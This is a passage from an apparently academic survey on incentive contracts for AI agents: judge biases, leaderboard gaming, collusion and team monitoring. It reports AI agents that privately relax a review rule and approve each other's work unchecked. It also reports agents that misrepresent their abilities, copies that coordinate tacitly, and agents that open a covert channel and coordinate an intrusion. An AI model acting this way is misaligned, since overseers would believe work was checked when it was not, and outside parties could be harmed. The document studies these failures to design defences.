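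The index is useful for ranking qualities by risk, but Wang and Huang wrongly state that a scored quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. In the first row of the table, the index for tests is 0.75, yet tests get 69 units instead of the ideal 50. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others.

Comparing agents does not stop them from neglecting qualities that the reward leaves out, and it can make the neglect worse because it allows a stronger incentive. If a team compares two agents on test results alone, that incentive will push both to write less maintainable code.

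### Pleasing the judge

Judges who pick the better of two outputs overvalue some features, though they may seem to take everything into account. An agent can improve those features with little effort, so they become the measured quality in the multitask problem.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five language models as judges on pairs of answers built to differ in only one respect. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one used headings, bullet points and other formatting. In another, one answer was about 2.8 times as long but added no facts. An unbiased judge would have called every pair a tie. For each judge, the table shows the share of pairs in which it preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other answer.

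| Judge | Bias towards formatting | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

An agent can gain a lot from these biases. If a judge has a formatting bias of 0.68 and never declares a tie, the formatted answer wins 84% of the time. In the earlier tournament, an agent would need to produce 1.4 more units of output than its peer to win that often.

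Four of the five models preferred the formatted answer 73–97% of the time, but two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred it only 57% of the time on average, so easier reading probably doesn't fully explain the models' preference. This human check is small, and all five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may behave differently. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares speech models, found a length bias in human judges too, at 12.9% compared with 17.3% in model judges.

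When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. An agent therefore can't win with formatting alone if its work is obviously incomplete, and the judges' bias matters most when the answers are close in quality.

Training an agent to win such contests may teach it harmful or deceptive behavior as well as formatting tricks. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites a study by El and Zou in which agents trained to compete for audience approval also behaved more harmfully. It also cites a study in which agents that bid for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result.

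Soumik also tested several remedies. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered Claude's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Showing each pair in both orders, and calling it a tie when the verdicts differed, brought Gemini 2.5 Flash closer to human verdicts on ordinary questions. But this method lowered every judge's accuracy, by up to 11 percentage points, on pairs where the clearly worse answer was superficially appealing, because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

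In Soumik's study, asking judges to score five criteria separately changed their agreement with people by between −1 and +2.2 percentage points. *CARE* (2026) is more optimistic, citing earlier work in which splitting a rubric into criteria made judges rely less on superficial features. Soumik's result may be weak because the judges also gave an overall verdict, which didn't have to depend on the five scores. Combining the scores by a fixed formula would test the idea better. In the meantime, the principal can strip formatting from the outputs before the judge sees them, which takes almost no effort.

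### Choosing what enters the comparison

A provider can also gain by submitting many versions of its work and having only the highest score count. If chance variation in each model's score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher-scoring of two identical models scores about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points too high.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated gaming on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that scores models by having users vote between two anonymous models' answers. The paper examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Providers could publish only the best variant's score and keep the others private.

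In a live test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise, but a provider can exploit that noise by choosing the higher score.

The size of the advantage is disputed. The paper's simulation gives about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and 50 points for twenty in another. Arena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each give a gain of about 11 points, which fades as new votes come in. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the providers they criticised.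 Arena also makes the fair point that if the variants really differ, testing helps a provider find its best model.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allow providers to test several variants privately. A model tested this way has a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes after its release. This is a good remedy for lucky private tests, because luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to the new ones.

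New votes don't help if a provider releases several near-identical models and benefits from whichever ranks highest. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that adding a copy of a competitive model benefits its provider when there are enough models and votes, even if all voters share the same standards. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, adding a single copy moved some models up at least seven places. Small differences in score matter this much because the models are so close, with the top model beating the twentieth only 58% of the time.

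Their remedy is to make each provider rank its own models in advance. The site then caps a model's score at the lowest score of any model that its provider ranked above it. Suppose a provider submits the two copies that scored 1052 and 1069. If it ranked the luckier copy first, its best score is 1069. Otherwise, both copies score 1052. The provider cannot know in advance which copy will be lucky, so on average it does no better than by submitting one copy. A provider may still misreport its ranking, for example to protect an open-weight model that competes in a separate category.

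A model's rank also depends on the choice of opponents and questions. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 public votes to simulate changing the opponents or the questions, and found that some models could rise by up to 15 places. They did not test this on a live leaderboard, and a larger leaderboard would take proportionally more manipulation. When wins by strong models were given more weight, adding opponents raised a model by at most 8 places instead of 15, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. To limit manipulation through the choice of questions, they suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight.

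Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, because Fleisig and colleagues could often identify a model from its answers. A principal that runs its own comparison can do better by choosing the tasks and opponents itself, at random, and accepting a fixed number of submissions from each provider.

### Flatter slopes, separate scores and random checks

A flatter slope weakens the incentive for every form of gaming, including those the principal hasn't thought of, but also the incentive to do good work. It makes most sense where gaming is easy and hard to prevent, as with sabotage in a shared workspace. If hiding reports or fixing the number of submissions can keep a provider from gaming, there is little reason to sacrifice the provider's effort as well.

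Scoring each quality separately keeps an agent from making up for poor security with good formatting. The principal can also set a minimum standard for each quality and compare only the outputs that meet all of them. But someone has to list the qualities first. Wang and Huang point out that the list grows quickly for agents that use tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If every pair does, ten tools create at least 55 qualities and twenty create at least 210. Evaluating two qualities per tool would then cover at most 36% of them with ten tools and 19% with twenty. These percentages count rare interactions as heavily as common ones, so they probably exaggerate how much of the value goes unmeasured.

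Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score covers only one quality, however sophisticated the judge. This seems mistaken, because a single score that weighed every quality as the principal does would give the agent no reason to neglect any of them. But a judge who can score this way, such as an expert who reads the whole patch, costs too much to use on every task.

The principal can have such an expert score a random sample of tasks. Suppose the reward slope on tests is 3, and an expert scores maintainability on one task in ten. If the team pays 3 per unit of maintainability on those tasks, the expected slope is only 0.3, and the agent still uses 90% of its computation on tests. If the team pays 30 per unit, the expected slope is 3 for both qualities, and the agent divides its computation equally between them. A rare check can work as well as a constant one if the reward is large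 enough and the agent can't tell which tasks the expert will see. But large, rare payments are risky for a small provider, and in training they would make the score noisier.

Checks may also achieve less when everyone uses them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divide their capacity between doing useful work and raising a proxy score, for example by passing a test without solving the problem. If every firm spends more on verification, agents do more useful work and firms want to hire more people to work alongside them. Wages then rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly restores the incentive to chase the proxy. More verification doesn't always raise welfare, though a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can.

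## How can agents game the comparison together?

Agents can game a comparison together by all reducing their output by the same amount, which leaves the differences between their outputs unchanged. This is a form of collusion, which means agents acting jointly to raise their rewards without doing the work the principal wanted. Collusion can start with an explicit agreement, but it can also develop gradually without one.

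### Slacking in step

Take two equal agents with b and c both equal to 1, and suppose the principal subtracts all of the peer's output from each agent's reward:

w_1 = s + y_1 − y_2

When the agents act independently, each supplies an effort of 1, which lowers its payoff by 0.5. The difference between their outputs averages zero, so each expects to receive s. If both agree to cut their effort to 0, each still expects to receive s, and its payoff rises by 0.5. The principal pays as much as before but loses all the output.

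In a single round, each agent has an incentive to defect. If its peer slacks, an agent that returns to an effort of 1 gains 1 in expected reward and loses 0.5 to the extra effort. The peer has the same incentive, so both end up working.

Repetition can remove the temptation. Suppose each agent slacks only as long as the other has always done so, and works in every round after that. An agent that defects gains 0.5 now and loses 0.5 in each later round. Let δ be the discount factor, which is how much an agent values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Slacking lasts if

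0.5·δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.5

which holds when δ is at least 0.5. The discount factor also includes the chance that the two agents meet again. Two providers that compete for the same customer's tickets every day should have a δ close to 1. A model that handles one ticket and keeps no record of it has no later round to lose.

The agents also need to notice when a peer defects. This is hard if they see only their own rewards, and much easier if the principal publishes everyone's output after each round.

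If the principal subtracts only a share k of the peer's output, the agents gain less from slacking together. When both supply the same effort e, each gets s + (1 − k)·e − e²/2, which is largest at e = 1 − k. At that effort, each agent gains k²/2 compared with working at 1. With k at 0.5, for example, the best joint effort is 0.5 and the gain is 0.125. The gain from defecting shrinks by the same proportion, so the agents still need a δ of at least 0.5.

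The weight that filters out noise thus also determines how much agents gain by colluding. In the earlier example with risk-averse agents, subtracting half of the peer's output raised the principal's gain from each agent from 0.17 to 0.20. If the agents collude under that contract, their effort falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the principal's gain falls to 0.04 per agent, while each agent gains only 0.02. The principal should therefore compare these agents only if it thinks the chance of collusion is below about one in five.

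### Fruit pickers who held back

People hold back under relative pay. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) compared fruit pickers' productivity under relative pay, where one worker's effort reduced the others' earnings, and under piece rates, where it did not. The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates.

The pickers held back more when they worked alongside friends, but only when workers could monitor one another. Bandiera and colleagues conclude that the motive was not pure altruism, since an altruist would hold back even when unseen. The pattern fits the repeated game, in which each agent has to see that the others are keeping to the arrangement. Shame could also explain it, since workers may not have wanted to be seen working hard when this hurt their colleagues, unlike in Corgnet and colleagues' experiment,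 where hard work helped them.

### Contracts that leave no bad equilibrium

Agents can also slack without agreeing to. If an agent's reward depends on matching a peer's report, and it expects the peer to make that report up, its effort is wasted. Both may then do no work, even if they would be at least as well off both working.

Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, look for the cheapest contract that rules this out. Their model is about people such as engineers who review related parts of a system. Each agent has a task at some point on a line from 0 to 1, and each point has a hidden answer, A or B. The principal knows the answer at 0. An agent can pay c to learn the answer at its own point, while the report of an agent that shirks is unrelated to the answer. Two tasks at a distance d have the same answer with probability

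1/2 + e^(−λd)/2

where λ is now how quickly answers change along the line. Nearby tasks are therefore better checks on each other.

The best contract is a one-way chain, in which no agent's pay depends on a report from further down. The principal pays the first agent a bonus when its report matches what the principal already knows, so this agent does better by working, whatever the others do. The second agent receives a bonus for matching the first agent's report. Since it can work out that the first agent will work, it does better by working too, and the same reasoning applies to each later agent.

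An agent that guesses matches its neighbour half the time, so working raises the chance of a match by e^(−λd)/2. The bonus must therefore be slightly above 2c·e^(λd), and the expected payment is about c·(1 + e^(λd)). Even for an agent at the same point as its neighbour, the expected payment is about 2c, because guesses match so often.

For example, suppose c is 1, there are two agents, and neighbouring answers match 80% of the time. The table compares the chain with two alternatives.

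| Contract | Agent 1's expected pay | Agent 2's expected pay | Total | Is shirking by both an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal's knowledge checks both agents | 2.67 | 3.78 | 6.44 | No |
| One-way chain | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 | No |
| Agents check each other | 2.13 | 2.67 | 4.80 | Yes |

In the last contract, agent 1 receives its bonus only if its report matches both the principal's answer and agent 2's report. This contract uses more information, as the informativeness principle recommends, so it is cheaper. But if agent 2 shirks, working raises agent 1's chance of a bonus by 0.15 instead of 0.30, which is too little to justify the effort. If agent 1 shirks, agent 2 gains nothing by working. In this example, ruling out the outcome in which both shirk costs the principal 11% more.

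The chain also affects which tasks the principal assigns. Distant tasks are hard to check, so the principal assigns every agent a task closer to what it already understands. In the paper's example with four agents, the furthest one works at 0.63 instead of 0.89, so the team learns less about the unfamiliar end of the project.

Secrecy can nearly remove this cost. The principal usually spreads the agents out, but with a small probability p it secretly gives two of them the same task. One then checks the other, and the checked agent receives a bonus of about 4c/p if they agree. An agent working at its usual point can't tell whether it has a secret partner, so all of them work, and the expected payment falls to about 2c each. Duplicating a task in secret is easy with software agents. But if p is 1%, the bonus is 400 times the cost of effort, which few customers would promise.

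*Managing Information Production in Teams* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2024), an earlier version of the work, lets agents also choose what to report. The chain is again the cheapest contract whose only outcome is that agents work and report truthfully.

Neither version covers agents that actively collude. In the example, agent 2 keeps 1.67 after the cost of working. If agent 1 leaks its report, agent 2 can copy it, collect 3.33 without working, and share the gain with agent 1. If agents can talk but not pay each other, Ichihashi and colleagues suggest penalising reports that match too closely. If agents can pay each other, those higher in the chain may need incentives strong enough to outweigh any bribe.

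### AI agents that approve each other's work

When language models review each other's work over a long interaction, they tend to start approving it without checking it. Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced a game in 2026 that shows how this happens. Two agents each solve a task, exchange messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. They repeat this for ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of its peer's work. A log runs to thousands of characters, but the messages hold only about a thousand, so the rule requires both agents to reject every time.

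*PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) reports that agents in the original study began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models. The paper attributes this to the feedback. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the peer's work was correct. The peer is right 87% of the time, so always accepting earns 8.7 points on average and always rejecting earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule against this keeps receiving feedback that its verdict was wrong. Nearly all the Qwen3.6 agents in that study wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it.

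Better models are not necessarily safer here, because the more often a peer is right, the more an agent gains from blind acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks of the ten models on Luo and colleagues' test sequences, and both of its agents accepted without checking the log in 82% of episodes.

This differs from coordinated slacking because accepting earns more whatever the peer does, so neither agent is tempted to defect and they need no threats or promises. They do it because the reward conflicts with the rule, which the game also makes impossible to satisfy. Most of the work they accept without checking is correct, but a team that relies on such reviews would believe that someone had checked the work when nobody had.

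The obvious remedy is to keep rewarding correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues show that the penalty has to grow with the peer's accuracy. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty must exceed 11 when the peer is right 87% of the time, and 36 when it is right 95% of the time.

### Training on verified evidence

Luo and colleagues instead trained a model with a score that depends on whether the evidence arrived. An agent with the complete log scores 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An agent without it scores 0 for rejecting the work and −1 for accepting it, even if the work turns out to be correct. A program checks whether the log arrived, so the agents cannot get a better score through persuasion. During training and testing, the agents still saw the original misleading feedback.

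The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on 192 interactions of six episodes each. They then compared it with the untrained version on ten new task sequences.

| Over ten episodes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Individual verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |
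| Work accepted once the complete log had arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |

The first two rows come from the version in which the log cannot fit, and the last two include a version in which it can. The last row matters because a model could also stop colluding by rejecting everything. The agents' own work did not get noticeably worse either, but only because the training also scored each agent on its own task. In a shorter run without that score, the model solved 80.8% of its tasks, down from 85.8% before training.

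Training mainly changed how agents responded to the feedback. After learning that a rejection had been "wrong", the untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and 72% of those notes led it to accept without the log in the next episode. For the trained model, these figures were 32% and 9%. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained model still accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. The partner did so in 69% of its own, so working with a trained reviewer didn't correct its behavior.

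The improvement was smaller when the log could be sent in full. The share of verdicts that were acceptances without a complete log fell from 47.5% to 33.0%, although the trained model had often received a log that was nearly complete or differed only in formatting.

All of these results come from pairs of agents in one game. The method should also work for rules that a program can check, such as approving a patch only after its tests pass. It would be much harder to apply to a rule requiring reviewers to read the code carefully.

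### Can copies of one model coordinate without messages?

Copies of one model could slack together without exchanging messages if each expects the other to choose as it does. In the joint-slacking example, suppose an agent chooses between efforts of 0 and 1 and believes that its peer will make the same choice with probability m. It expects s − (1 − m) from slacking and s + 0.5 − m from working, so slacking is better for it if m is above 0.75. Two copies that read the same prompt may well match that often, so they could slack together even in a single round.

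People disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, because its choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. In Malenfant's game, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 behaved roughly as if they expected their teammate to do as they did, though other explanations fit too.

Copies could also settle on whatever option stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who called such options focal points. For two code reviewers, "no bug found" is an obvious focal point, and if they are rewarded for agreeing, they can earn the reward by always reporting it. Peer prediction is harder to game this way, because its uninformative equilibrium requires one agent that always reports a bug and one that never does. Identical copies cannot divide these roles unless something distinguishes them, such as their names.

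There is some evidence that agents can coordinate without messages. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites work in which language models that set prices kept them above the competitive level without communicating. It also cites a study in which models from the same family were more likely to converge on the same choice when they could not talk. In the paper's own version of the mutual-review game, pairs of copies could exchange messages, but no pair of GPT-6-Luna agents explicitly agreed to approve each other's work. They came to approve it by privately relaxing the rule. These results don't show that copies would cut hidden effort together, but a principal shouldn't assume that a lack of communication prevents it.

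It is also hard to ensure that agents don't communicate. Luo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used a package repository to exchange messages. The agents then coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Audits, different models and shorter memories

Once mutual approval has formed, it is hard to stop by changing the incentive. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 interactions at the second episode in which both agents accepted without the log, then resumed each interaction with a single change. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting.

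| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each acceptance without the log lost the agent 10 points, which cancelled the reward for a correct acceptance. Rejecting was then never worse than accepting, so these agents were following a habit rather than best-responding. Two of the three models mostly kept accepting without the log, even though the audit message identified the violation.

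This audit caught every violation, so random audits with the same penalty would probably be even less effective against an established habit. They look more useful for prevention. In the joint-slacking example, each agent saves 0.5 per round, so checking one round in ten is enough if an agent that is caught loses more than 5. Under limited liability, the principal must be holding at least that much of the agent's pay. Unlike a comparison between agents, an audit measures work against a standard that they cannot lower together. Ichihashi and colleagues' chain suggests auditing the agent whose work the principal understands best, then using that agent's reports to check the others.

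Using different models gives limited protection against collusion while the reward still favours it. Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer built on a different model, and mutual approval returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, probably because every model gets the same reward and can learn to collude from it. Using different models should help more against copies that slack because each expects the other to do the same, and it may also reduce shared errors.

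Rotating partners should break up the repeated game. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of meeting the same peer in the next round, its discount factor for that pairing is at most 0.1. But habits can survive a change of partner, so rotation could spread them. When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the newcomer never accepted without the log, while the remaining agent still did so in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward still running, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini pairs that kept one experienced agent returned to mutual approval more often than pairs of fresh agents reached it.

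Erasing both agents' memories stopped the collusion in every case, but only because the reward had also stopped. When the reward continued, all 15 fresh DeepSeek pairs were approving each other's work again within five episodes. Partial erasure is even less reliable. Cahyono deleted only the past messages, the private notes or the reasons given for each verdict, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted material. Agents also need memory to do long tasks well, so erasing it would make their work worse.

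The most effective change was making the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told agents that complete logs would now fit in a message, and planted faults in one agent's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. A principal should therefore check that its reviewers can do an honest review before it penalises them for skipping one. Making honest work possible would not stop two providers from slacking to save money, because they could always do the honest work, but it cost more.

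## How many agents should be compared, and which ones?

A principal that compares agents to filter out shared luck needs only a few peers for each agent, because each additional peer improves the benchmark less than the one before. The best peers face the same luck as the agent, and their ability matters much less. If the principal instead rewards agents for a joint result, it must consider how noisy a large team's result is and whether each agent trusts the others to work. All the results below are theoretical, and nobody has tested them on AI agents.

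### A benchmark averaged over several peers

In the earlier noise model, the principal subtracted a share k of one peer's output. Suppose it now subtracts a share of the average output of n peers. Averaging keeps the common shock intact but divides the variance of the peers' own luck by n, so the variance left in agent 1's adjusted output is

τ²·(1 − k)² + σ² + k²·σ²/n

This is smallest when

k = n·τ²/(n·τ² + σ²)

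The table uses the earlier example, in which r, c, τ² and σ² all equal 1, and assumes that the principal uses every agent's output.

| Number of peers | Best share to subtract | Variance left | Best slope | Principal's gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.227 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.238 |
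| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The first peer removes half of the variance that any number of peers could remove, and four peers remove 80%. Mistakes about k also matter less with more peers. With nine peers, subtracting the whole average leaves a variance of 1.11, almost the same as subtracting the best share.

Averaging helps less if the peers' own luck is correlated. If the peers are all copies of one model, the agent is a different model, and the correlation between the peers' own luck is 0.5, even an unlimited number of peers is only as useful as two independent ones. Copies of the agent's own model are better, because subtraction removes the effect of a weakness they share with the agent, just as it removes a common shock. But they are less useful for confirming an answer, and they may slack together more easily.

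### What duplicated work costs

If all the agents work on the same ticket, the team pays for several patches and normally uses one. In the example, the team gains 0.167 with a single agent. With two agents on the same slope and a patch picked at random, the best slope falls to 0.20 and the gain to 0.10. The better benchmark is worth much less than the second agent's work costs.

The team can do much better by using the best patch, if it can tell which one that is. With σ² equal to 1, a second patch adds 0.56 to the expected quality of the best, a third adds 0.28, and a tenth adds only 0.05. So the main reason to put several agents on one ticket is to have a choice of patches, and the benchmark is a by-product. The number of agents should depend on the resources needed to produce and review another patch.

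A team that wants peers only as a benchmark can compare agents on different tickets in the same codebase. These agents share less luck than agents on the same ticket, but none of their work is wasted. If half the variance of the common shock comes from the codebase and half from the ticket, one peer on another ticket raises the gain per agent from 0.167 to 0.174. An unlimited number of such peers raises it to 0.20, the same gain as with one peer on the same ticket when the team uses both patches.

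### Changing the team instead of the slope

The number of agents also matters when they work together and nobody can separate their contributions. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) studies a principal that chooses the team's size and its incentive slope at the same time. The principal sees one noisy signal of the team's total effort and rewards every agent based on it. The result therefore applies to joint rewards rather than to rewards based on comparing outputs.

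The N agents are identical. Each has an effort cost of c·e²/2 and dislikes risk to degree r. The signal has variance G(N)·σ², where G grows faster than N because larger teams are harder to measure. With pay of s + b·y, each agent chooses e = b/c, as before. If a unit of effort is worth q to the principal, the best slope for a given team is

b = q/(1 + r·c·G(N)·σ²)

and the principal's profit is N·q·b/(2c).

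Adding 1% more agents therefore raises profit by 1% if the slope stays the same, but the extra noise makes a lower slope optimal. Suppose G(N) = A·N^γ, with γ above 1, and write x for r·c·G(N)·σ². One per cent more agents then raises x by γ% and lowers the slope by γ·x/(1 + x)%. The team is the right size when this loss is also 1%, which happens at x = 1/(γ − 1). Putting this into the formula for the slope gives

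b = q·(γ − 1)/γ

Risk aversion, the cost of effort and the noise have all dropped out. They affect only the size of the team.

For example, let q, r, c and A equal 1 and γ equal 2. If σ² is 0.01, the best team has ten agents and a slope of 0.5. If σ² rises to 0.04, the best team has five agents and the slope is still 0.5. A principal that kept all ten agents would have to cut the slope to 0.2 and would earn 1.0 instead of 1.25.

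Ray calls this a general result in his abstract, but he proves that the slope stays constant only if G is a power function like the one above. For a broader class of functions, adjusting the team merely reduces the change in the slope. For instance, if G(N) = e^N − 1 and a rise in noise shrinks the best team from three agents to two, the slope falls from 0.68 to 0.57. If the team stayed at three, the slope would fall to 0.31.

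The noise model used for comparisons leads to different advice. When agents share a common shock and also have their own luck, the variance of their total output is N²·τ² + N·σ². This is not a power function unless one of the two terms is zero. With q equal to 1, the best team size and slope are

N = 1/(τ·√(r·c))

b = 1/(2 + σ²·√(r·c)/τ)

The best team size does not depend on the agents' own luck. If r and c are 1 and τ² is 0.01, the best team always has ten agents, but the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.33 as σ² rises from 0 to 0.1. So a principal should find out where the noise comes from before deciding to change the team size rather than the slope.

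The result also requires agents that dislike risk. If r is zero, the best team size has no upper limit. Ray suggests that an AI agent might dislike risk because a low payoff could exhaust its budget and shut it down, or that r could stand for a preference for safety. The budget explanation might apply to a small provider with a fixed computing budget, but not to a large one.

The mathematics isn't specific to AI. In *Optimal Team Size and Monitoring in Organizations*, Liang, Rajan and Ray (2008) had already found that adjusting team size weakens or removes the effect of risk on incentives, which they offered as a reason the expected trade-off between risk and incentives is hard to find in data. Results on risk and team size differ across models. *Project Characteristics, Incentives, and Team Production* finds that riskier projects should have larger teams, although project risk is not the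 same as noise in measuring effort.

### Adding a supervisor

In an extension, Ray adds a supervisor, which may be another AI agent. Its monitoring effort m reduces the variance of the team signal to G(N)·σ²/m. The principal can't observe this effort either, so it pays the supervisor according to the same signal. The supervisor monitors to make its own pay less risky, which also reduces the workers' risk.

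If G is a power function, the workers' slope is the same as without a supervisor. The supervisor's slope is √(N/2) times the workers', so it changes with the size of the team. Noisier measurement weakens the supervisor's incentive because the principal responds to noise by shrinking the team, and a smaller team needs less supervision.

A supervisor is worth hiring only if it allows a larger team. When γ is 2, the team has to be more than twice as large as it would be without a supervisor. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers.

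This supervisor works only because it dislikes risk. An AI supervisor that cared only about its average reward would do no monitoring, since monitoring doesn't change that average in the model. A principal would probably do better to reward the supervisor for the accuracy of its reports.

The workers in the main model are identical, so it can't be used to decide what to do with a weaker one. Ray notes that when costs differ, higher-cost agents should get lower slopes, and he doubts that the slopes would stay exactly constant as conditions change. He conjectures that teams with more high-cost agents should be smaller. Every agent adds the same amount of noise in this model, so a principal who had to drop someone would presumably start with the agent whose effort costs the most.

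### Which agents to judge together

*Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2021) allows agents to differ. Each agent either works or shirks, and working raises its chance of completing its task. The principal can make only a limited number of checks, so it divides the agents into groups and learns whether everyone in a group succeeded. Agents have limited liability, and everyone is risk-neutral. The reward is again joint, with no comparison between agents.

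If the principal only needs working to be one possible equilibrium, grouping doesn't change what it pays. But to rule out an equilibrium in which everyone shirks, the principal has to order the agents in each group and pay each one enough to work even if everyone after it shirks.

In the earlier example, a patch passes with probability 0.8 if the agent tests it and 0.4 otherwise. Each colleague that skips its tests halves the chance that the whole group passes, so the bonus an agent needs doubles with each colleague that might skip. The expected payment to an agent is therefore twice its effort cost, doubled again for each agent after it in the order. Agents with low effort costs should come first, because payments to earlier agents are doubled more times.

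Suppose testing costs 1 for two of the agents and 4 for the other two. The table shows the total the team pays to make testing the only equilibrium.

| Groups | Total expected payment |
|---|---|
| All four agents together | 48 |
| Two pairs, each with one low-cost and one high-cost agent | 24 |
| A low-cost pair and a high-cost pair | 30 |
| Both low-cost agents with one high-cost agent, and the other high-cost agent alone | 28 |
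| Each agent alone | 20 |

Smaller groups are cheaper, so the principal should use every check it can afford. Groups should also be as equal in size as possible, because the doubling makes a large group disproportionately expensive. If each of the four agents had a cost of 1, two pairs would cost the principal 12, while a group of three and a single agent would cost 16.

Pairing each high-cost agent with a low-cost one is cheapest because it puts a low-cost agent first in each pair. The low-cost agent tests regardless of what its partner does, and the high-cost agent can rely on that. If the two high-cost agents are paired with each other, one of them must be paid double.

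Halac and colleagues say that high-cost agents receive lower rents, but by rents they mean the markup over the cost of effort. In the mixed pairs, a low-cost agent's expected pay is 4 for effort that costs 1, and a high-cost agent's is 8 for effort that costs 4. The high-cost agent has the lower markup, but it keeps 4 after costs while its partner keeps 3. Its bonus is also twice as large (12.5 against 6.25), so its incentive is steeper.

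The principal can't always mix agents freely. Four agents might handle consecutive stages of a project, and the team can check only neighbouring stages together. If the two low-cost agents come first, it can't form the mixed pairs. The cheapest option is then to check the last high-cost agent alone and the other three together, which costs 28. High-cost agents therefore tend to get closer monitoring, which is an alternative to paying them a larger bonus. An even split would be cheaper, though, if the high-cost agents' cost were less than 3.

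These rules are less certain when "weaker" means less likely to succeed. Halac and colleagues show that mixing is best if a weak agent's effort barely improves its chance of success, but they don't give a general rule. They cite one real case of mixing, an Indian garment manufacturer that paired managers and workers of different ability. Its managers said in a survey that this helped every team meet a minimum standard.

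A random check could make grouping unnecessary. If the team judges one of the four agents alone, chosen at random after the work is done, and pays four times the usual bonus, every agent tests and the expected total is 20. Halac and colleagues doubt that firms can do this, because they usually have to set up performance measures in advance, where workers can see them. The objection seems weaker for coding agents, because a software team can keep all the patches and decide later which one to test.

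### Pairing unequal agents in a contest

Mixing strong and weak agents can also look attractive when agents compete. Li, Wang and Ye (2026) compare competition over results with competition over process in *Design, comparison and selection of two competition incentive mechanisms*. They conclude that both can motivate agents, but that too much competition over results hurts the principal. They also rank a strong–weak pair first, a strong–strong pair second and a weak–weak pair last. If a principal has two strong agents and two weak ones, this ranking favours two mixed pairs, as in Halac and colleagues' model.

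The reason can't be the same, however, because a strong partner helps a weaker agent under a joint reward, while a strong opponent discourages it in a contest. Suppose two strong and two weak agents compete in pairs for the earlier tournament's prizes, and a strong agent has a head start of 2 over a weak one. Total effort is 4 if agents of equal ability are paired, but about 1.5 if each strong agent faces a weak one. A principal that rewards only the winner should therefore match agents of similar ability or use a handicap.

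When relative performance evaluation makes the reward linear in the difference between outputs, a stronger peer lowers an agent's expected reward but not its gain from working harder. The principal can offset this loss by raising the fixed part of the reward. It can then choose peers by how much luck they share with the agent, regardless of their ability.

### When one rating for two agents is cheaper

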